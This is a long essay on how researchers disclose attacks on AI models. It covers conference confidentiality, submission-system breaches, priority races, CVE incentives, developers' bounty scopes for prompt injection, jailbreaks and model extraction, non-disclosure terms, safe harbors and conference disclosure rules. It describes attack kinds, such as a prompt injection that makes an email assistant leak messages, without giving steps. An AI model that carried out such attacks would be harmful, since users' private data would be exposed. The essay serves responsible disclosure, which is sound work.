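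NeurIPS's confidentiality rule bars a reviewer who works for the affected company from telling it about the flaw, and there is a good case for this. If reviewers reported to their employers, authors would have reason not to submit attack papers to any conference with industry reviewers. The employer could also fix the flaw quietly before the paper came out. But the reviewer's silence leaves users exposed to a flaw that one person at the company already knows about. The reviewer could reduce the harm without breaking confidentiality by asking the conference chairs to press the authors to notify the company.

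Lent and colleagues suggest that the authors might have avoided the dilemma by planning coordinated disclosure from the start. If the company already has their report, the reviewer no longer has to choose between protecting users and keeping the paper secret. The reviewer may recognize the attack from the report and learn who wrote the paper. That weakens anonymous review a little, but giving the company a chance to protect its users matters more.

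The websites that hold confidential papers also have flaws. On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then people had collected names and other details for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's submissions, and had begun circulating them. ICLR also received reports that people may have been exploiting the bug since November 11. Someone posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair.

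The bug affected other conferences too. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* refers to exposed identities across many conferences, and a statement from ACL describes unauthorized access to the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. None of these accounts reports a leak of confidential manuscripts, so the bug probably gave attackers no new technique, but it could have revealed to a rival group or an annoyed developer who wrote an anonymous attack paper.

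A breach seven weeks later did expose papers. Many security conferences use the submission system HotCRP. Its creator, Kohler (2026), reported in *Security notice 202601* that an attacker had downloaded files for about 500 submissions to CCS 2026, a major security conference. The attacker couldn't single out a particular paper or see the names of authors and reviewers. The organizers contacted the affected authors on January 16, the day of the breach, according to the conference's news page, ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS 2026* (2026).

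The attacker's 500 papers from a security conference probably included some descriptions of unfixed flaws. Authors who had already notified the developer could warn it that the details had leaked and ask it to fix the flaw quickly. Those who had planned to wait for acceptance would have had to make their first report that day, when the attacker already had the paper.

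## Credit, priority and the race to publish

Holding back a finished attack paper hurts its author if somebody else publishes the same result first, or if the author needs the credit by a certain date. The amount of harm depends partly on what the author's field gives credit for.

In machine learning, the first public version of a paper, often a preprint, usually settles who had a result first. This rewards speed, because preprints don't have to pass peer review. Acceptance at a top conference comes months later and rewards work that reviewers consider sound and new. In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR tells reviewers to ask whether a paper contributes new knowledge, which is harder to argue once a rival has published something similar. Citations accumulate over years and go to the papers that later authors build on or remember. Press and social media attention comes within days and, for an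 attack paper, probably depends as much on the target's fame as on the quality of the research.

Security researchers want acceptances and citations too, but they have other ways to earn credit. A bounty usually pays only the first person to send a valid report. A company may thank the finder by name when it announces a fix. The flaw may also get a CVE number, which the finder can list in a paper. A private report can lead to all three, and the organization that issues the CVE number can reserve it while the flaw is still secret. A security researcher who waits 90 days to publish may therefore already have some credit, while a machine learning researcher who waits usually has nothing public to point to.

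### The cost of a delay

Suppose that rivals reach and publish the same result at a constant rate m per day. The chance that one of them does so within W days has the same form as the chance that attackers rediscover a flaw, but here only people who publish count. If being first is worth V₁ to the author and being second is worth V₂, the expected cost of waiting W days is:

(1 − e^(−mW)) × (V₁ − V₂)

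If there is a 0.5% chance each day that a rival publishes, the chance that one publishes first is about 14% over 30 days and 36% over 90. The doctoral student who found a flaw in an email assistant would face this risk if each of the two rival groups had a 0.25% chance a day, because the chances of separate groups roughly add up. These daily chances are guesses, but in March 2024 two groups did publish similar model-stealing papers within days of each other.

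W should include only the days when the author could have published but didn't. The student reports the flaw on September 1 but needs until September 25 to finish the paper. A 30-day window then delays the finished paper by six days, with a 3% chance that a rival publishes in that time. A 90-day window delays it by 66 days, with a 28% chance. If the student had reported the flaw only after finishing the paper, the chances would have been 14% and 36%. Reporting a flaw as soon as the attack clearly works therefore protects the author as well as the company's users.

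### Evidence from structural biology

The formula also requires an estimate of the gap between first and second place. I don't know of a good one for attack papers, but there is one for biology.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these researchers to upload each structure to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication. Hill and Stein used the upload and release dates to find races, in which two or more teams independently finished the same or a very similar structure before any could see a rival's. The team whose structure came out first won. There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

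Both teams had finished, so the losers would probably have been first if the winners had not existed. Winners were somewhat more likely to work at top-50 universities, so winning was not completely random, but adjusting for such differences changed the results only a little.

Losing the race to publish, or getting "scooped", hurt less than researchers tend to assume. Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations over five years and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The winning paper got about 56% of the two papers' combined citations.

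Most of the loss came from where the papers appeared. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the gap in citations shrank to 4%. Leading journals seldom accepted a paper submitted after a rival's had come out. Of the scooped papers that did get into journals like *Science* and *Nature*, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out. This gives authors who have to delay publication a reason to submit the paper for confidential review first and wait afterwards.

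Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the paper that beat it. The biologists put the chance of getting scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while in the most comparable part of the data it was 8%. Only 9% of those invited replied, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. But the difference is large, and it matters for disclosure because researchers decide whether to wait to publish based on what they expect to lose.

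The table applies the formula to three sizes of loss, assuming rivals publish at a rate of 0.5% a day. It gives each result as a share of the value of being first.

| Loss from coming second | Cost of a 30-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21%, the measured loss of citations | 3% | 8% |
| 59%, the loss biologists expected | 8% | 21% |
| 100%, if the winner takes everything | 14% | 36% |

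Even the first row may overstate the loss from a short wait, because the loss depended on how far behind the second team was. Papers released within a month of each other did equally well, while a paper that came out eight months late got about half as many citations as the winner. A rival who publishes during a 30-day wait can be at most 30 days ahead. If the loss grows steadily from nothing to 50% over eight months, the expected loss falls to about 0.4% for a 30-day wait and about 3.7% for a 90-day wait. But the slowest teams may have had weaker papers, so the delay may not explain the whole loss.

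Publishing second could lose a team less credit for an attack paper than for a protein structure, or more. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper mostly confirms the first. Two attacks on the same chatbot may work differently and teach readers different things, which should leave more credit for the second. But the developer may change the chatbot after the first paper comes out, and then the second team can no longer demonstrate its attack. Machine learning also moves faster than structural biology, so being three months late may lose the second team more credit. The 21% figure is therefore only a rough guide, though it makes it unlikely that the second team gets no credit at all.

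Fear of losing can also make the research worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who weigh the benefit of improving a paper against the risk that a rival publishes first. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, teams in the most competitive races in the same protein data uploaded their findings two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and their work was significantly worse. An author who has to wait for a developer anyway could use the time to test the attack on more models or repeat the experiments.

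### Who can afford to wait

Losing a race did more harm to scientists early in their careers. Hill and Stein found that scooped novices, meaning scientists who had first published at most seven years earlier, got 34% fewer citations over the next five years, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. Novices were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences in that time, while the difference for veterans was less than 1%.

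Reputation also affected how the two teams shared the credit. When a well-known lab beat a little-known one, it got 65% of their combined citations. When it lost, it still got 54%, more than the winner. The little-known lab got 46% for winning and 35% for losing. Coming second reduced either lab's share by 11 points, which was about a quarter of the little-known lab's winning share but only a sixth of the well-known lab's.

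Newcomers to machine learning have fewer chances to recover when a rival publishes first. For 2027, ICLR lets authors submit only one paper written entirely by people who have never had a paper accepted at a major machine learning venue. The organizers introduced this limit because submissions were growing too fast for the review system, and about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author among that year's reviewers. A student can avoid the limit by having an established supervisor as co-author. Students without such a co-author can submit only one paper to the conference that year.

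Researchers looking for a job may lose out by waiting to publish, even if no rival appears. If applications are due in mid-November and the notification window ends on November 30, the applicant can't point to a public paper. The formula leaves out this loss, which doesn't depend on chance. A large company's research group can wait more easily because it has other papers coming out and its members already have jobs. Such a group sets a good example when it gives a developer 90 days, but an unemployed researcher gives up more by doing the same.

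### Do concurrent-work rules protect authors who wait?

Machine learning conferences have rules for papers that appear at nearly the same time. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated preprints and published papers that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous, and reviewers could not reject a submission because of a comparison with one. Authors still had to cite and discuss such papers and, where feasible, compare results. A paper that had influenced the submission counted as prior work whatever its date, and submissions very similar to a contemporaneous paper received extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit.

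ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* treats work as concurrent if it became public less than two months before the deadline for full papers, unless the two papers share an author. Authors don't have to discuss concurrent work. The 2026 deadline was January 28, so the cut-off fell on November 28, 2025.

ICLR also used a two-month window for its 2026 conference, but counted from the date a paper appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. Authors did not have to compare their work with papers that were only on arXiv, however old. This is the most generous of the three rules for an author whose rival has posted a preprint.

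All three rules count back from the submission deadline, so they protect authors who submit a paper and then keep it private better than authors who delay submitting it. Suppose a rival posts a preprint of the email assistant attack on October 10, 2026. If the student's paper is already under review at ICLR, the preprint came too late to count against it. But ICLR makes submissions public during review, so submitting there would break the student's promise to wait 90 days. If the student keeps the promise by holding the paper for ICML, and the next deadline again falls on January 28, the preprint will be 110 days old by then and ICML will treat it as prior work. The student found the attack first and warned the company, but would have to persuade reviewers that the paper adds something to the rival's.

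If an author's wait ends on the submission deadline, a 30-day wait avoids this problem, but during a 90-day wait, a rival who publishes in the first month still counts as earlier under the ICML rule. None of the three rules mentions the date on which an author discovered an attack or reported it to a developer, though NeurIPS leaves finer judgments to the area chair. The rules also apply only to reviewers, so readers can still cite whichever paper they saw first.

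### Vulnerability numbers as academic credit

CVE numbers are meant only to identify flaws, but security researchers have come to treat them as a sign that a flaw matters. For *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (2025), Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues searched 7,785 papers from the four leading security conferences. The share that mentioned a CVE number rose from 10.7% in 2010–2014 to 18.7% in 2020–2024.

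They also surveyed 103 people, most of them professors and nearly all experienced as both authors and reviewers. Of these, 68% said CVE numbers improved their impression of a paper, though only 10% thought the numbers should help a paper get accepted. More than half wrongly believed that somebody always verifies a flaw before it gets a number. Among authors, 35% had received reviews that mentioned CVE numbers when their paper claimed none.

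People may not review papers the way they say they do. Before revealing the subject of the survey, Schloegel and colleagues showed participants part of an invented abstract. Half read that the method had found "several CVEs" and the other half read "several vulnerabilities". The two groups' ratings of the paper's real-world impact did not differ significantly. This is evidence against an unconscious bias, but reviewers may still openly cite CVE numbers when they argue for a paper. Of 19 papers that claimed CVE numbers and got into the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, at least five had them listed among the published reasons for acceptance.

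If authors expect a reward for CVE numbers, they have a reason to collect them. Schloegel and colleagues traced 1,803 numbers that authors claimed as their own findings in 304 papers from 2020 to 2024. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 66% of the flaws. Most of the rest had no public information or were in software that nobody seemed to support, but in 52 cases the maintainers disputed the flaw or its importance for security. One paper claimed ten numbers, although the developers had rejected three of the underlying reports as invalid before the authors could have submitted it. Other authors obtained several numbers for essentially one bug. A number also doesn't show that the author warned anyone. In one case, the reporter cited a page stating that nobody had contacted the maintainer.

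These cases are a minority, and the same incentive can also encourage authors to notify developers. Authors usually get a CVE number by reporting the flaw to the people who can fix it, so those who want one for a paper have a selfish reason to report. Authors who attack AI models mostly lack this reason. Papers on adversarial machine learning and backdoors mentioned an average of 0.05 CVE numbers each, compared with 7.6 for papers on fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

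Issuing more numbers for attacks on models would give their authors a similar incentive, but it could also distort what reviewers value. Koch, Hartung and colleagues warn in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* that wider duties to disclose, and to report the results, could lead reviewers to care less about whether a paper is new and sound and more about whether its authors managed to report something. Their concern is with privacy research, but it applies to attacks on models too. A researcher who attacks one company's chatbot knows whom to notify and might get a number. A weakness in gradient descent affects far more systems, but there is no obvious developer to notify, so its finder could have less to show a reviewer who looks for numbers.

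## What happens when a researcher reports a model flaw

A researcher who wants to warn a developer usually has to go through the developer's reporting program, whose terms can delay publication for longer than a 90-day notification window. Some developers have no program, and many of those with one don't treat every attack on a model as a flaw.

### Finding somebody to write to

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for a way to report flaws to each of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched the companies' websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. Another 40% ran bounty programs, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact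 address.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 168 policies they had found into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what those companies wrote about AI into 422 passages and labeled each by theme. To check the labeling, two of them separately labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

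They then put all 264 companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) tell researchers how to report AI flaws, though only nine of them actively encourage such reports and eight send them to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" companies (44%) have a reporting channel but no rules about AI flaws. The other 103 (39%) are labelled "restrictive", though only seven of them refuse reports about AI and the other 96 have no reporting channel.

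A company may act on a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention such flaws. For example, the maker of Cursor, a programming assistant, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Companies that develop the underlying models were much easier to reach than the rest, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel. An academic who attacks a well-known model will therefore nearly always find somebody to write to.

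It is harder to know whom to tell about a flaw in a product built on another company's model. The company behind the doctoral student's email assistant may have licensed its model, and either company may need to fix the flaw. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* says researchers who find flaws in an OpenAI model through Copilot should report them to OpenAI. But smaller companies often don't reveal whose model they use. Piao and colleagues want these companies to name the model or forward reports to its developer, and others have proposed a coordination center to forward them.

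### Which attacks count as flaws

The table shows how often the policies that Piao and colleagues read listed some common AI flaws as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (model stealing) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
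| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept a flaw that they define by its effect on security, such as letting one customer read another's data. They are less consistent about flaws that they define by the attack technique or by what the model says. The same prompt injection could fit two rows of the table, so an author should start the report with what the attack does to a victim.

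The largest developers make a similar distinction. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security flaws. It covers prompt injections that hijack another user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This cut-off is strange because if an attack works 40% of the time, an attacker who sends the victim three emails has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

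Google launched a reward program for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such, but pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it can steal another user's data without the user clicking on anything, and as important if the user has to click. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and only decides whether to investigate. Anthropic's policy dated May 7, 2026, limits its public bounty program to its infrastructure and code.

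| Developer | What the public program covers | Where to report a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Private bounty rounds on particular harms, by application |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | A separate email address |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's data, leak it or steal a model's parameters | Feedback tools inside each product |
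| Microsoft | Security flaws that affect other users | The usual portal, marked "AI derived harm" |

The student's attack makes an assistant reveal private messages, so it could qualify for a bounty at OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. A researcher who finds an ordinary jailbreak can report it to all four companies but can't expect a bounty from any of their public programs.

### Why developers limit what they accept

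The most common reason that companies in Piao and colleagues' sample gave for excluding an AI flaw was that nobody had shown it to have a serious effect (eight companies). Seven said that the model was behaving as expected, five that they could not reproduce such flaws reliably, and four that the risk was low. Two, including OpenAI, said that they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behavior "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In its newer program, OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

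This is a sensible rule for spending money, because a company pays bounties for information it can use to fix something. If thousands of differently worded requests get past the same safeguard, paying for each one would be expensive, and the company might learn very little after the first few.

The volume of reports is a related problem. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, allow the company to suspend people who send many reports that no human has checked. Anthropic closes false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. It also warns that it will probably close new reports of some ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates, because it is already working on a broader fix. A researcher who independently finds one of these may get nothing for good work.

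Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks are weaker. Piao and colleagues quote the company as arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first argument works for rude language but not for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the chatbot. OpenAI, by contrast, offers $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards.

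Disclosure policies have also been slow to follow research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample listed such attacks as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. The software company Asana accepted reports of it in 2020, a year after related academic work. Most of the catching up happened in 2023 and 2024, which account for 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies but only about 45% of the papers and public incidents that Piao and colleagues counted.

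The flaws companies accept reports about are also a poor match for the problems in public incidents. Piao and colleagues linked 320 public incidents to companies in their sample. About 41% of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, which only 5% of the companies accept as reportable flaws. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably overcounts embarrassing chatbot answers and undercounts less visible security breaches. Some companies may also have been accepting AI reports under older, general rules. Even so, a researcher with a new kind of attack probably won't find a category for it on the reporting form.

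### Getting an answer and agreeing on a date

The first reply usually comes quickly. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers (2025) sets the same target but excludes jailbreaks and other model behavior. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a researcher who reports even a serious attack on a hosted assistant may not get one. Microsoft typically takes two weeks to reproduce and assess a report. A researcher who disagrees with its decision can ask for one further review within 30 days.

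Agreeing on a publication date is harder. OpenAI asks researchers not to publicize a flaw while it works on a fix, and offers to coordinate a date once it has a fix or has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives them written confirmation. Its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic will soon give other software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws, and it would be fair to set a similar limit on how long outside researchers must wait.

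Microsoft denies the bounty to any researcher who sets a deadline for a fix at any point, so researchers can't follow ordinary coordinated disclosure and still get paid.

### How a bounty can take away the right to publish

Microsoft also forbids bounty participants to disclose an unfixed flaw "as part of paper reviews or conference submissions", so even sending the paper to confidential reviewers would break the agreement. After the fix, the author can describe the research in general terms but must wait another 30 days before releasing detailed attack code or anything else that would make attacks easier.

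Suppose the email assistant belongs to Microsoft, which fixes the flaw on October 1, a month after the student's report. By then the student has missed the September 25 conference deadline, and can't publish the details until October 31, 30 days after the fix. If Microsoft doesn't fix the flaw until November 30, the student has to wait until December 30. If Microsoft never fixes it, the restriction has no obvious end. A student who submits the paper anyway may have to return the bounty and could lose access to the program.

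The student might not receive the money, because Microsoft pays bounties for public-sector employees, including those in education, to their employers. Anyone who reports a flaw to Microsoft accepts the bounty terms, but can opt out of the program by email. An author with a conference deadline should opt out before sending the report and ask Microsoft to confirm in writing that the paper can go to reviewers.

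Platforms that run bounty programs for other companies can add restrictions. Researchers submit reports to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty through Bugcrowd, one such platform, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, all reports are confidential unless the company running the program decides otherwise, including duplicates and reports the company rejects as out of scope. Researchers also assign their rights in the results to Bugcrowd. A researcher could therefore receive no payment, see the flaw go unfixed, and still need permission to publish.

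Each company can replace these defaults in its own program's rules, so an author has to read both. Bugcrowd advises people who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the company. That is good advice, but an author with an unusual attack may not learn that it is out of scope until after submitting it.

Private programs can be even stricter. In its April 2026 bounty on biological risks, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous questions. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward, but participants still have to sign an agreement.

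There is a strong case for never publishing a prompt that helps people make biological weapons, but a much weaker one for hiding that someone found it or how long the company took to respond, since neither fact would help an attacker much. An agreement that covers all findings and communications can still prevent researchers from disclosing these facts.

Security researchers have objected for years to bounty agreements that restrict disclosure. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget's Culafi that the non-disclosure rule in OpenAI's original bounty program was "shortsighted". She argued that the public should hear about flaws that OpenAI chose not to fix, and that the best researchers refuse to sign away their rights for payment that isn't guaranteed. At the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, Kendra Albert argued that bounty agreements let companies silence researchers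 while leaving flaws unfixed, which coordinated disclosure was supposed to prevent. A student could hardly afford to challenge one of these agreements in court, even though, according to the talk summary Schneier posted in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, contract law does not always make them enforceable.

### Account bans and legal risk

Researchers can lose their accounts before they report anything, because testing an attack may break the developer's terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that some also worried about their chances of getting a job there.

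Prosecution is less likely but harder to rule out. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, as saying that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who steals data through a chatbot to demonstrate a flaw is fairly clearly doing security research, but someone who tests whether the chatbot gives biased or dangerous answers may not be.

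One remedy is a safe harbor, a developer's public promise not to punish good-faith research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection in February 2025. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard version, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith researchers from terms of service that would hinder their work, promises not to take legal action, and agrees to tell others that the research was authorized if someone else sues. The exemption matters most for an academic because it removes the usual grounds for closing an account.

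Companies must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, whereas its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programs. Many companies write their own safe harbor instead. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of those that didn't. However, a safe harbor for security research may not protect someone who tests a model's behavior.

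Microsoft's fairly broad promise treats research that follows its bounty terms as authorized and waives conflicting site rules, but it can't bind other companies whose systems the research touches. An author who submits a paper on an unfixed flaw to a conference would break those terms and might lose some of this protection along with the bounty. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so, an arrangement HackerOne advises against. Anthropic also doesn't mention account bans, and it is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, which the program excludes.

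Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law. None of them protects authorized security research that uses an advanced model, though none creates an offense for researchers either. Disclose.io expects developers who have to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks to refuse more requests that merely look like hacking, including some from researchers.

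The risk of a ban also affects when authors report a flaw. A student who needs one account to finish the experiments has a reason to wait until they are done before telling the developer. If the paper's publication date is already set, each week of waiting leaves the developer one less week to respond.

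## Disclosure rules at security conferences

Some security conferences can reject a paper if its authors took too long to tell the developer about a flaw, which gives authors a reason to report flaws early. The pressure to do so varies by conference and year.

The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Each conference's organizers set their conditions in a yearly call for papers. The table compares what recent calls require of authors who have found a flaw. It includes USENIX Security's stricter rules for 2026 because that year's ACM CCS *Call for Papers* refers authors to them.

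| Conference | Must authors notify the developer? | By when? | What must the paper cover? | Possible penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, unless they can justify a delay | As soon as they find the flaw, and before submission | Whom they told and what came of it | Rejection |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No explicit rule | No date | Nothing specific; an ethics appendix is encouraged | Rejection on ethical grounds |
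| IEEE S&P 2027 | Yes | Recommended by submission, required by the rebuttal deadline | Steps taken or planned, and reasons for any delay | Rejection |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Follows USENIX Security 2026 | Follows USENIX Security 2026 | Risks, benefits and steps to limit harm | Rejection without review if the ethics section is missing |
| NDSS 2027 | They should if the flaw could have a high impact, but a plan is enough | No date | The disclosure or the plan | Rejection |

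The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) invites "novel attacks on machine learning". Its 2026 announcement doesn't mention notifying developers, but the announcement is a short notice that refers authors to the conference's website, where the full call may require it.

### USENIX Security's rule for 2026

USENIX Security's organizers based their 2026 rule on the usual reasons for coordinated disclosure. They expected authors to report a flaw as soon as they found it. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors had told nobody about the flaw before submitting and gave no convincing ethical argument for the delay.

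That argument had to show that waiting was better for users or the public. Fear of losing an account or alerting a rival would not be enough. For a flaw that affects many organizations, the organizers suggested going through a coordinator such as CISA.

The rule has two gaps. Only the authors know when they found the flaw, so the submission deadline is the one date reviewers can check, and an author can meet it by emailing the developer the night before. The rule also sets no minimum time between notifying the developer and making the paper public. USENIX Security lets authors post preprints during review, so an author could notify a company on Monday, submit on Tuesday and post the paper on Thursday. Reviewers might object, but the author would have disclosed the flaw before submission.

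USENIX Security's 2025 guidelines had nearly the same passage on disclosure as the 2026 version, but they were less strict. The conference told authors that they did not have to follow the guidelines precisely, and reviewers could ask for a revision if a disclosure was missing. For 2026 the conference abolished major revisions, which left rejection as the main penalty.

The 2026 rules also required every paper to include an ethics appendix. By default, authors had to list everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and explain why they had decided to go ahead. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) make such a list for one of their own projects, a tool that finds flaws in the networking software of small devices. The list includes the software's maintainers,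 the research team, attackers who might use the tool on other products, companies that build the software into devices, the people who use those devices, and the wider public.

For the doctoral student's attack on an email assistant, a similar list would include the company, the maker of the underlying model and the assistant's users. It should also include everyone who has written to those users, since their messages could leak too and they never chose to use the assistant. An author who thinks only about the developer is likely to miss these people.

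Authors who tested a commercial model through its public interface also had to consider the costs to the company and the effects on other customers. If the tests broke the terms of service, the 2025 guidelines required authors to justify this in the paper. Under the 2026 guidelines, authors were still expected to have weighed the risks but could leave out some or all of the details. This change is sensible because a written justification is also an admission that the company could use against the authors.

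The disclosure rule can conflict with a bounty program. USENIX Security expected researchers to report flaws immediately, but a researcher who reports one to Microsoft without opting out of the bounty terms could lose the right to submit the paper to the conference.

### What the 2027 call leaves binding

For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but still strongly encourages authors to write one. It recommends the 2026 guidelines as a source of examples and methods, but doesn't repeat the instruction to report flaws as soon as authors discover them, or the warning about papers whose authors told nobody before submission.

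The program committee (the conference's reviewers) still assesses the ethics of the research and its implications, and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. If authors don't discuss ethics adequately, the committee may ask them for more information. An author who has notified nobody no longer breaks an explicit rule, but would be unwise to rely on the change, because reviewers may well keep treating the 2026 rule as the standard.

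In 2026, authors who had not notified the developer had to justify this in writing, unprompted. In 2027, a reviewer has to notice that the paper doesn't mention disclosure and ask about it. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for new or serious risks. That may work for experienced security researchers, who know that they should notify the developer. Machine learning researchers are less likely to know this, so a written rule would help them most.

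USENIX gives no reason for making the appendix optional, but the requirement had been unpopular since it began in 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because papers lacked the section. One program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Still, more than half of the 20 people interviewed said that writing about ethics had helped them think about their research.

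### The rebuttal deadline at IEEE S&P

IEEE S&P strongly recommends that authors notify the developer before they submit, and requires them to do so by the deadline for the rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviewers' questions. The chairs allow a later date only in exceptional situations. Authors who haven't notified the developer by submission must explain why and describe their plan for doing so.

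IEEE S&P 2026 already had this rule. In its second cycle, authors had to submit papers by November 13, 2025, rebuttals by February 17, 2026, and final versions by April 17. They could therefore wait until the rebuttal deadline, 96 days after the submission deadline, to tell the developer about a flaw. The developer would then have 59 days before the final version was due, after which the paper went online. In the first cycle, the figures were 81 and 53 days. In both cycles, a developer notified on the last allowed day would get less than the traditional 90 days but more than the 30 that Project Zero and Anthropic are moving toward. An author who posted a preprint, which IEEE S&P allows, could make that time much shorter.

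The IEEE S&P rule does not cover papers rejected in the first round. The conference sent out its early rejections for that cycle on January 19, four weeks before rebuttals were due, and only papers that survived the first round got a rebuttal. Researchers whose papers were rejected early never reached the deadline for notifying the developer. They could take an unreported flaw to another conference, where the wait would start again. USENIX Security's 2026 rule covered such papers because it applied at submission.

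IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers can't accept a paper on the promise that its authors will notify the developer later. They may reject a paper for a missing disclosure, and its authors must then wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting it there. By then, the developer may have retired the model that the paper attacks.

Authors who delay notifying the developer may also have trouble telling reviewers once they have done so. For 2027, IEEE S&P gives some papers a form of rebuttal that may not include new material, and it immediately rejects papers that break this rule. The ban is probably aimed at new experiments, but authors who want to report a late disclosure should ask the chairs first. IEEE S&P also tells authors to leave full CVE numbers out of submissions, because a number could reveal who found the flaw. So reviewers often have to take the authors'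 word that they reported it.

An older approach set the deadline for notice relative to the publication date. The *Submission Guidelines* for a 2025 IEEE security workshop, which share much of IEEE S&P's wording, describe notice of 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with authors' ethical obligations. IEEE S&P probably used the same window in its earlier calls. Because publication comes months after submission, an author could follow such a rule and still submit a paper before notifying anyone.

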